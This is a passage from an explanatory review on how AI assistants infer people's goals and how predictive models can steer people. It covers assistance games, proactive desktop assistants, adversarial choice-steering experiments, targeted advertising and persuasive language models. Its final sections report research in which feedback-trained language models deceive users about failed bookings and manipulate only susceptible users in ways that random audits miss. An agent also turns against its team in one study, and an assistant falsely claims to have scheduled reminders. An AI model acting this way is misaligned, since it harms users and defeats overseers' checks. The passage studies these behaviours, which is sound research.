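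At the time, agents usually learned games through self-play, which means practising with copies of themselves. This had worked very well for competitive games such as Go, where a wrong forecast does little harm. If an agent prepares for its opponent's best move and the opponent plays a worse one, the agent does no worse than it expected. In a cooperative game, the partner's mistakes hurt both players. In the paper's example, an agent goes left because a perfect partner would then secure 8 points for both. The partner chooses badly, and they get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

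Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate them. They then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents: the new one, one trained by self-play, or one trained with a population of other agents. The new agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

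The self-play agents made mistakes because they acted as if their partner would behave like them. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would go round in only one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Human players learned to work around these habits, which probably made the differences between agents smaller than in simulations.

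Another possible explanation for these results is that the imitation was clumsy and somewhat random, so practising with it may have taught the agent to cope with many situations, whether or not the imitation resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent to play in any kitchen as a test. Zhang, Liang and colleagues have since trained such an agent without any human data (*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 2026). It practised in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens with six artificial partners, including versions of each from early, middle and late in their training.

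Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens where it had not trained. It had the highest average score, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable. So varied practice can work well without human data. But none of the other agents had practised with an imitation of people, so the experiment can't show whether varied practice is better than practice with such an imitation.

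During training, the agent also had to forecast the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. When trained without this task, it did worse with unfamiliar artificial partners. Its forecasts of people's movements were better than chance, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had learned to recognise a partner's general skill more than any specific intention. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but took it to another pot if the partner was a beginner, to make sure at least one soup got finished.

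Predicting a partner's actions is enough only while both players want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although onion soup would score more efficiently. An agent that has learned only efficient onion strategies spoils the player's soup. Better forecasts of when the player will pick up a tomato would not fix this, because the agent would still be working towards the score.

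### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formal version of the helper's problem, now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ, while the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible value. The aim is to find a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, discounted over time.

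In an assistance game, the robot shares the person's reward instead of copying it. For example, someone's behaviour in the morning may reveal that they want coffee. The robot earns its reward when that person gets the coffee. If it copied their reward, it would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help them.

The assistant's reward depends on what the person wants, which it doesn't know, so it has a reason to find out by watching, asking, or waiting before it does anything it can't undo. Designers don't have to program these behaviours as separate aims. The person also has a reason to teach the assistant what they want.

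Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example about office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The robot initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

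If the person ignores the robot and makes two staples, those staples are worth 1.02 to them. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each item, their own work is worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then concludes that they value both items equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to them, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

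A person who knows that an assistant is watching may act differently from one who is alone. A robot that uses ordinary inverse planning assumes that people act as if alone, which can leave them unable to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks are in place, and the person adds the third. The shape the person wants needs a block at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

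Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot initially gives it a probability of 0.25, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone building the first shape would certainly do this, and someone building the second would do it half the time. The probability of the first shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 0.4, so the robot still completes the second. Putting the block on top would only have strengthened the robot's mistaken belief. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person cannot stop it from building that shape.

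The robot can avoid this problem by treating the person's action as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side suggests they want the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step when the person and the robot can each work out which action should signal which goal. The robot may misread someone who wasn't trying to signal anything, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it would still be easier to control, because the person's actions have more effect on what it does.

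Finding the best policies is very hard in most assistance games, since the assistant has to plan for everything it might learn later. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly. It measures the methods' success against a fixed fraction of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned.

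### Whether to act, ask or wait

A single decision is easier to calculate. Suppose that correct help is worth 1 and silence is worth 0. Wrong help is worth −2, because the person has to undo it. Asking always leads to correct help, but the interruption costs 0.5, so a question is worth 0.5. If the likeliest goal has a probability of p, acting on it is worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

Acting is better than silence if p is above 0.667, and better than asking if p is above 0.833. In the junction example, the probability that the walker was heading for the café after one left turn was 0.881 with a β of 1, and 0.731 with a β of 0.5. A helper that could run ahead and order a coffee should therefore do so if β is 1 and ask if β is 0.5, even though the walker made the same turn.

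The helper could also watch one more turn. After a second left turn, the café would be likely enough for the helper to order the coffee. After a right turn, the two goals would be equally likely again, and the helper should ask. The table gives the average value of each choice, assuming help is just as useful one turn later.

| Choice after one left turn | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order the coffee now | 0.64 | 0.19 |
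| Ask now | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Watch one more turn, then order or ask | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

Watching is best in both cases, as long as the loss from delay is less than 0.21 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Delay often does cause some loss. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals as they watch, points out that late help achieves little, but that an early mistake can also cause a large loss if the assistant has to change course.

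Silence is never the best choice here because asking always has a positive value. If the walker were on an important phone call and an interruption carried a penalty of 1.2, asking would be worth −0.2, so an assistant that had to choose immediately should act if p was above 0.667 and otherwise stay silent. If instead wrong help were worth −10, perhaps because the assistant was booking a flight that could not be cancelled, acting would be better than asking only if p was above 0.955.

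These thresholds also depend on p being accurate. A helper that assumes a β of 1 when the true value is 0.5 will be 88 per cent confident but right only 73 per cent of the time. It will order the coffee, which is worth 0.19 on average, when asking would have been worth 0.50.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The walker had two possible goals, but a person building a house has far more. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, a game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person could see the blueprint of the house. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant estimated which type of block belonged at each position rather than considering the houses one by one. The pair earned a point for every correct change and lost a point for every wrong one.

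A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this task. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could build more itself. In their own method, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action, and a separate search program uses these predictions to choose what the assistant should do.

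The assistant needed a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several kinds of simulation, including the three in the table. The error measures how badly each simulation predicted what real people did when building alone.

| Simulated person | Prediction error | Share of house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% |
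| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built much more slowly than people do. The best assistants had generally practised with the simulations that planned ahead as well as imitating people. Centaur was similarly better at predicting people's choices than at acting in their place.

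The planning simulation needed 245 block changes when it worked alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. Another assistant, which worked like autocomplete, saved only about 5 changes. It predicted the builder's next action without trying to identify the house, and carried out the action when it was confident. Predicting only the next action can save the person just that action, but an assistant that has worked out the shape of the roof can build it while the person does something else.

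Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and they didn't know which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also made significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

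These results are good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from someone's actions quickly enough to be useful. But Minecraft is a favourable setting, because the blueprint gave everyone a complete and unchanging goal, and an unwanted block takes one action to remove. Someone writing a paper has no such goal, and an unwanted suggestion can break their concentration.

### Helping people at their own computers

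In 1998, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft described Lumière, a project that tried to infer what users of office software were doing and whether they wanted help. It used their recent actions, the state of the program and any questions they typed. The prototype estimated the probability that the user wanted help, and offered it when that probability passed a threshold the user could adjust. Lumière's research contributed to the Office Assistant, the animated paper clip in Microsoft Office 97, but the Office Assistant used simpler rules to decide when to appear and became notorious for interrupting people.

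Horvitz is also one of the creators of the General User Model, which Shaikh and colleagues used to build an assistant called Gumbo. Gumbo watches a person's screen, thinks up suggestions and tries to carry some of them out before showing them. It interrupts if:

P × B − (1 − P) × C > −P × M

P is the probability that the person will find the suggestion useful, B is the benefit if they do, C is the harm from an unwanted interruption, and M is the harm from failing to offer useful help. Under this rule, the assistant shows the suggestion when P is above C / (B + C + M). If B is 1, C is 2 and M is 0, the threshold is 0.667, the same as for acting instead of staying silent at the junction. If M is 1 instead, the threshold falls to 0.5.

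A language model supplies all these numbers, using what Gumbo has learned about the person. In practice, too many suggestions passed the test. The rule applies to each one separately, but a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first, so the researchers added a limit of one suggestion a minute.

Five people used Gumbo for five days, and on the first day it only watched. They rated 25 per cent of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and two wanted to keep it afterwards. One participant was moving across the country with a roommate, and Gumbo worked backwards from the moving date to produce a plan that suited their budget. Participants judged about 21 per cent of the suggestions to be on the right track but badly carried out. For example, Gumbo told one person that it had scheduled reminders, which it could not do. It also offered to do things that people had already done or were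 about to finish. All five were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and the trial included no other assistant for comparison, so it mainly shows that some people found some of the help very useful.

Shao and colleagues' desktop assistant, Coco, learns when to offer help. A model running on the person's own equipment decides whether to make an offer based on recent screenshots and a summary of past activity, and Coco then learns from the person's response. Learning only from rejected offers could teach it to stay silent, so it also searches the record for moments when the person repeated an operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help. If Coco had not offered help just before one of these moments, it treats that as a possible mistake.

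Ten people used Coco for a week during their everyday computer use. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or dismissing an offer unread as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a missed need. Coco's average F1 across the ten people rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, its F1 was zero for six people because it made no offer they found helpful, but all six later received helpful offers.

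The final figure is probably too high, because people don't always ask when they want help. For example, 10 accepted offers, 10 rejected ones and 9 direct requests give an F1 of 0.51. If there were also 20 occasions when the person would have welcomed help but didn't ask, the true F1 would be 0.34. The trial also had no group using a version of Coco that didn't learn, so some of the increase could have come from people discovering what Coco was good at and asking for help less often.

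By the second day on one author's computer, Coco had learned a rule that the word "TODO" on the screen was a good reason to offer help. By the fifth day, it offered help only when the author was filling in the missing part, not while the author was scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that the author preferred to insert checked material without help.

Coco's larger test simulated users by having a language model decide, from recordings of computer tasks, when each of four imaginary people would want help. One wanted as much automation as possible, and another wanted to learn and preferred help only when stuck. The table shows the results for the smallest of the three models tested, averaged over the four people. The false-alarm rate is the share of moments needing no help in which the tested model offered help anyway.

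| Version | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Given the true description of the person | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Coco, after learning from examples | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Learning from examples worked better than being given the description that had determined the right answers, but it also increased false alarms fivefold, which F1 only partly reflects. F1 was 0.81 for one imaginary person but only 0.21 for another. These scores measure how well one language model can learn another's judgments about when people want help, so they are much weaker evidence about real users than the week-long trial is.

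Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, offer some evidence that what an assistant learns from simulated users can carry over to real ones. They trained an assistant on simulated weeks in the lives of 1,000 imaginary people, then let it adapt to 34 real people. The participants more often than not preferred its responses to those of versions without this training, and they reported more trust as it adapted. But they were responding to phone-like scenarios, so a badly timed offer did not interrupt anything they were really trying to do.

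### The habitual procrastinator

Suppose the researcher with the harsh reviews opens a video site after lunch nearly every day. An assistant could predict this, open the site at one o'clock and find something good to watch. The prediction would be right, and the researcher would probably accept the offer. But if the researcher wanted to spend the afternoon revising, the assistant would have made things worse, even though its prediction would count as a success on a measure such as Coco's F1.

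Shaikh and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own system: an accurate user model might help someone cancel meetings with their supervisor to make more time for ice cream. The researchers disagree about whether this would be a failure, and the first author suggests that their real self would enjoy procrastinating. Shao and colleagues also warn that an assistant that keeps adapting may reinforce bad habits, and recommend letting people inspect, correct and reset what it has learned.

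An assistance game rewards the assistant for satisfying the person's true preferences, but this alone doesn't avoid the problem because the assistant still has to infer those preferences. As discussed earlier under identifiability, behaviour alone isn't enough to determine which choices are mistakes.

The assistant could ask the researcher in the morning how the afternoon should go. This seems better than relying on the log, and it lets the researcher decide how much the assistant should interfere. But people may say what they think they ought to say, and their plans can reasonably change by lunchtime. If the assistant keeps blocking videos because of what the researcher said at nine o'clock, it could soon become hard to tolerate.

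The objection is much weaker for routine steps. Someone who exports the same chart every Friday is unlikely to have a deeper wish not to export it, so doing it for them is probably helpful. The objection is stronger when the person values doing the work. One Gumbo user who enjoyed planning trips was pleased that it offered ideas for a honeymoon instead of a finished plan. Another had been putting off a podcast a supervisor had recommended. Gumbo's outline drew useless connections to their research, but the attempt prompted them to listen to the podcast and then work on it for hours. They said they almost preferred this to a good summary, because they had done the thinking themselves.

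Knowing someone's goal for certain is not enough to decide when to help. In the human study in *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), participants play a teacher who has the solution to a brain teaser. They read a student's reasoning one step at a time and can interrupt whenever they like. The teacher knows what the student is trying to find, but has to judge whether the student would find it alone.

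### Widening a person's options

An assistant can also help people without inferring what they want. In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed that an assistant should increase a person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions can affect what happens next. If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about. A walker who can reach only the café and the library has 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant unlocks a gate that leads to two more places, it raises this to 2 bits without needing to know where the walker is going.

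Du and colleagues tested the idea in a game where a person and an assistant share control of a spacecraft and try to land it. A spacecraft spinning out of control will crash whatever the pilot does, so keeping it steady helps wherever the pilot wants to land. Counting every possible result would take too long, so their method measures how widely the results of random actions spread.

Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the same principle to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Their assistant completes code as long as it can predict what comes next, and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make. It only needs to predict the text, and it avoids committing the programmer to a guess about what the program is for. It would be little help to someone who wanted the assistant to make those choices too.

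An assistant that widens options can't satisfy the procrastinator either. Installing software to block the video site reduces the researcher's available actions, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to remove the block. Finishing things also closes off options. For example, a cook who has made tomato soup can't use the same tomatoes for a salad.

Helping one person in this way can also hurt another. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) simulated an assistant that shared a space with two people and increased the empowerment of only one. The other person often lost influence over the environment and earned less reward. Adding up everyone's empowerment would require deciding whose options count for more.

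Options also differ in value. An assistant could greatly increase the walker's empowerment by unlocking a hundred empty rooms, even if it left the library door shut. To know that the library matters more, the assistant needs at least a rough idea of what the walker might want.

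## How prediction helps a system influence people

Influencing someone means changing what they do or want, whether or not the change serves them. Suppose half the walkers at a junction turn left, and a café owner on the left-hand road wants more of them to. The owner can put up a sign that shows a cake or one that offers a discount. To choose between them, the owner needs to know that the cake would raise the share to, say, 55 per cent and the discount to 70. An accurate forecast that half will turn left doesn't help with that choice.

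A response model answers questions of this kind. It gives the probability of each action for each thing the influencer could show the person:

P(action | history, what the person is shown)

### Why a log may not reveal how people respond

Suppose an online shop has 1,000 keen customers, who each buy with probability 0.5, and 1,000 lukewarm ones, who each buy with probability 0.1. Its advertisement has no effect on whether anyone buys. The shop shows the advertisement to the 1,000 people it expects to buy, 900 of them keen and 100 lukewarm. About 460 of them buy something, compared with about 140 of the 1,000 who don't see it. A model trained on these records could predict purchases quite well, but anyone who used it to estimate how people respond to the advertisement would conclude that the advertisement more than triples sales.

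If the shop instead tosses a coin for each customer, the two groups will be alike on average and about 30 per cent of each will buy. This is why experiments on users are so useful to an influencer. Large websites run them constantly, so their logs can contain the random variation that a response model needs, which is usually missing from a log of someone's activity on their own phone.

### Whether steering people is easier than helping them

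The café owner can calculate which sign to use without knowing what the walkers want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a person's policy includes how they act in every situation, including when somebody is manipulating or coercing them. Someone who learned the walkers' whole policy from their behaviour could therefore work out which sign produces the most left turns, but still couldn't tell which sign leaves the walkers better off, because the policy is compatible with any preferences.

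The weak point is the phrase "the whole policy", because nobody has seen how people respond to a sign that doesn't exist yet. To predict the effect of a new sign, the owner needs a theory of why the old ones worked, and an estimate of what people want is often the best theory available. If the discount worked because the walkers are short of money, a free refill might work too. So influencers also gain from inferring preferences, though an inaccurate account of those preferences is still useful if it predicts the response.

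Helpers are also in a better position than the argument suggests, because they can learn a good deal from behaviour by making the modest assumptions about rationality discussed earlier.

Steering and helping still differ in the feedback they get. The owner can count customers and try another sign when one fails, but a helper can't count the walkers who will be glad, on reflection, that they went in. Trial and error therefore improves steering more reliably than it improves help, and this seems to matter more in practice than the theorem.

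### A neural network trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a learned model of people's choices is good enough to steer them. Their method has three steps:

1. People play a simple game in the ordinary way, and a recurrent neural network learns to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it. This is the learner model.
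2. The researchers freeze the learner model and train a second system, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls what the simulated player sees or earns, and receives a reward of its own when the player does what the researchers have specified. It needs hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run with people.
3. New participants play against the trained adversary.

In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times and earned one cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It aimed to make people choose one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The learner model followed each participant's choices, and the adversary used the model's internal state as a summary of that person's history.

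In simulations, the adversary worked within the limit by rewarding choices of the target several times in a row at the start and then only occasionally, which was enough to keep players choosing it. It assigned the other square's rewards to moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most went uncollected. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after such a try.

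In the second task, participants saw a sequence of 350 shapes. They had to press a key for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the participant was doing. It put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert.

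The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, especially when the participant had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version tried to make the two players' total earnings equal.

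| Task | People who trained the learner model | People who faced the adversary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the target 70% of the time |
| Pressing or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with the shapes in random order |
| Trust game, highest earnings | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than with random repayments |
| Trust game, equal earnings | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with random repayments |

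All these differences were statistically significant. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary produced it by changing only the order of the shapes.

The trust game also shows that the same method can be used for different aims. One adversary exploited people and another treated them fairly, but both used the same learner model and differed only in their reward.

The adversary depended on details of how people choose. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. The second adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, but got the model of people to choose it only 58 per cent of the time.

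The design has several limits. The learner model was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations the adversary creates. In the first task, the adversary did better against the model than against people, 76 per cent to 70, though the participants may also have differed from those who supplied the training data. The study compared the 70 per cent figure with an even split, not with results from a group that received rewards at random. Most importantly, the adversary controlled the rewards, which were the participants' only reason to prefer either square, whereas habits, friends and other websites also influence a person online. Dezfouli, who worked at the Australian research agency CSIRO, called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in an agency news release (CSIRO, 2021).

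### Choice engineering

The task with two squares came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) wanted to know whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They called using models choice engineering and using rules of thumb choice architecture, a term from the economist Richard Thaler. Entrants designed reward schedules, all with 25 rewards per option. Static schedules fixed every reward in advance, and dynamic ones could respond to the participant's choices.

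There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, so nobody can test them all on people. A model of the chooser lets a designer search them by computer. Before the competition, Dan and Loewenstein tried this on simulated choosers that used Q-learning.

| Schedule | Share of choices for the target |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb: target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% |
| Static, designed with the correct model | 64% |
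| Static, designed with a wrong model | 53% |
| Dynamic, designed with the correct model | 70% |
| Dynamic, designed with a wrong model | 52% |

In this simulation, a wrong model did worse than the rule of thumb, even when the schedule could adapt. The model was CATIE, which combines several tendencies, such as following trends and repeating the last choice.

Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that, among more than 3,000 people, a schedule based on the CATIE model steered choices significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or intuition alone. The paper presents this result as a success for engineering.

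The dynamic entries complicate that conclusion. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that beat all others, static or dynamic. It used no mathematical model of choice. While testing schedules on colleagues, the designers had heard people say they had worked out the logic, so they wrote a program with a pattern for people to find. It rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program hid the other option's rewards in moments when the person was about to confirm the pattern, and left the rest for the final trials.

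Participants chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate that Dezfouli and colleagues' neural network achieved in a separate experiment with the same task. *Behind RaCaS*, the winners' own account, reports that their best static schedule, also intuitive, reached about 64 per cent and did not differ significantly from the static winner. So the competition doesn't show whether engineering or intuition works better. A dynamic schedule also has an advantage over a static one, whatever its designer believes about psychology.

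In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI agent turned against the human team it was working with for 15 rounds. When the agent used a model learned from data, the team's score fell significantly below the level projected from earlier rounds. When it used a hand-built cognitive model, the fall was not significant. This evidence is weak because there were only 25 teams in total, but it suggests the opposite of the competition's result.

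Being steered cost participants little money. Those facing the winning program collected about 25 of the 50 rewards, no more than random clicking would earn. Participants who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 and the rest averaged 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People might explore more if more money were at stake.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their large effect, 1.16 standard deviations, with a recent meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, the meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.04. The comparison is a little unfair, because a nudge, such as a poster in a canteen, doesn't change the consequences of each choice, while these programs set what every click would earn. A games company or a delivery platform that sets bonuses has similar control over rewards.

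In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined how such attacks work. They used recurrent networks with only four internal units so that they could interpret what the networks had learned. They calculated where a person's tendency to choose would settle if the same event kept happening. For repeated unrewarded choices of one option, this value rose from log-odds of −0.24 to 1.11 under attack, or from a probability of 44 to 75 per cent. Responses to rewarded choices did not change significantly. This fits the adversary's tactic of rewarding choices only occasionally, which works only if people tolerate unrewarded choices.

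They also report that a person's starting tendency predicts how far an attack will shift it, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This may be of limited use, since the relationship could appear without anyone being especially susceptible. If everyone under attack ended up near the same value wherever they started, the slope would be about −1, because those who started lowest would move furthest.

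### Advertising based on behavioural traces

Outside the laboratory, an influencer rarely controls the rewards but can choose the message. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested whether records of behaviour help with that choice. They used an existing database of millions of users' personality-test scores and Facebook Likes, which people click to show interest in a page. The researchers found Likes typical of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh", and of introverts, such as the science-fiction series "Stargate". They then advertised to people who had liked one of these pages.

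The first campaign promoted a beauty retailer to women and reached about 3.1 million people. Each audience saw advertisements written for either extraverts or introverts. Women who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one (about 15 in every 100,000, compared with about 10). The match made no difference to clicks.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people with high or low openness to experience, which is a preference for novelty over convention. Matching the advertisement to the audience's openness raised installations by a factor of 1.31, and almost all of the effect came from people low in openness. In that group, 0.96 per cent installed the app after a matching advertisement and 0.41 per cent after a mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after a mismatched advertisement, but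 the difference was not significant.

A third campaign advertised a puzzle game to players of similar games, whose Likes suggested that they were introverted. A gentle message ("Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?") produced 15 per cent more installations than the company's usual call to action. Since everyone belonged to the same audience, this comparison alone can't show whether the message worked better because it suited introverts or because it would appeal more to anyone. Matz and colleagues report further analyses as evidence against the second explanation.

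Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that nobody had randomly assigned people to advertisements. Matz and colleagues chose the audience, but Facebook's software chose which people in that audience saw each advertisement, and such software looks for people who are likely to respond. If the software showed the matching advertisements to people who were already more likely to buy, matching would appear to work even if it had no effect. Delivery was uneven in the second campaign, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one reached 8,926. Matz and colleagues replied that the software was very unlikely to explain their results.

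Later work strengthens the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes research on the comparison tests that advertising platforms offer. A platform can deliver two advertisements to different mixtures of people, so these tests do not support causal conclusions as randomised experiments do. Advertisers can still use them to find out which advertisement will do better on the same platform with the same settings, which is often all they want to know. But a better result does not establish that a message worked by fitting someone's personality.

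### Personal data and persuasive language models

A language model can write a different message for every person, which advertisers could not afford to do by hand. Researchers have therefore tested whether personal information makes these models more persuasive. The results conflict, and the larger experiments mostly find small effects.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a human. This is rather indirect evidence about what the facts added, because a significant result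 in one condition and a non-significant result in another do not by themselves show that the two conditions differ.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, compared tailored messages with generic ones. Both changed people's attitudes, but tailoring had little or no additional effect. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had reached the same conclusion in 2024 with more than 8,000 participants. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the average change in opinion. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect. The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

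Personal data may still be useful for persuasion. All these experiments used profiles made up of facts or opinions that participants had supplied in questionnaires, and none used a behaviour log. A profile may contain too little about the person to help, just as Centaur's successors predicted individual choices no better when given someone's age and education. A month of screenshots could show which arguments someone has already rejected, whom they trust and when they are tired. The experiments also measured political opinions, usually after a single conversation, and used models much less capable than today's.

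### Influence that nobody intended

A system can learn to influence people without anyone asking it to. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 items a week. If the items are varied, the person clicks on 50 of them each week. If they are all about one political scandal, the person clicks on 40 in the first week, then becomes absorbed in the scandal and clicks on 70 a week. A recommender that maximises this week's clicks will show the varied items, but one that maximises clicks over ten weeks will show the scandal, because that gets 40 + 9 × 70, or 670 clicks, instead of 500. The recommender only has to learn which sequence of items leads to more clicks, and it can do that without any concept of changing the person's tastes.

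Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulations, recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. They trained a model on records of past interactions to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone used it. They then penalised recommenders for causing shifts too far from those considered safe, such as the shifts that would happen without the recommender's interference. The penalised recommenders avoided the manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

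The users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to rules the researchers had written. The simulations show that the incentive exists and that a learning system can find it, but they aren't evidence of how much any real feed has changed its users. The Twitter audit described earlier can't show this either, because it measured a single moment.

Planning only for the short term removes some of the incentive to influence people, but a recommender that plans this way can still change them by accident. Defining which changes to prevent is also hard. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues extended the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change and the system's actions can affect it. They compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for. Judging by the person's original preferences,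 for example, would count learning to love opera as a loss, while judging by their final preferences would reward the system for giving them tastes that are easy to satisfy. Each of the eight definitions either allowed influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious to be useful.

Training a language model to win users' approval creates a similar incentive. Marcus Williams and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to play the users. In one setting, the trained model told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another, it encouraged users to act on harmful impulses. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating the others properly.

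A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. With 2 per cent of users affected, a sample of 50 users has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. Further safety training and filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

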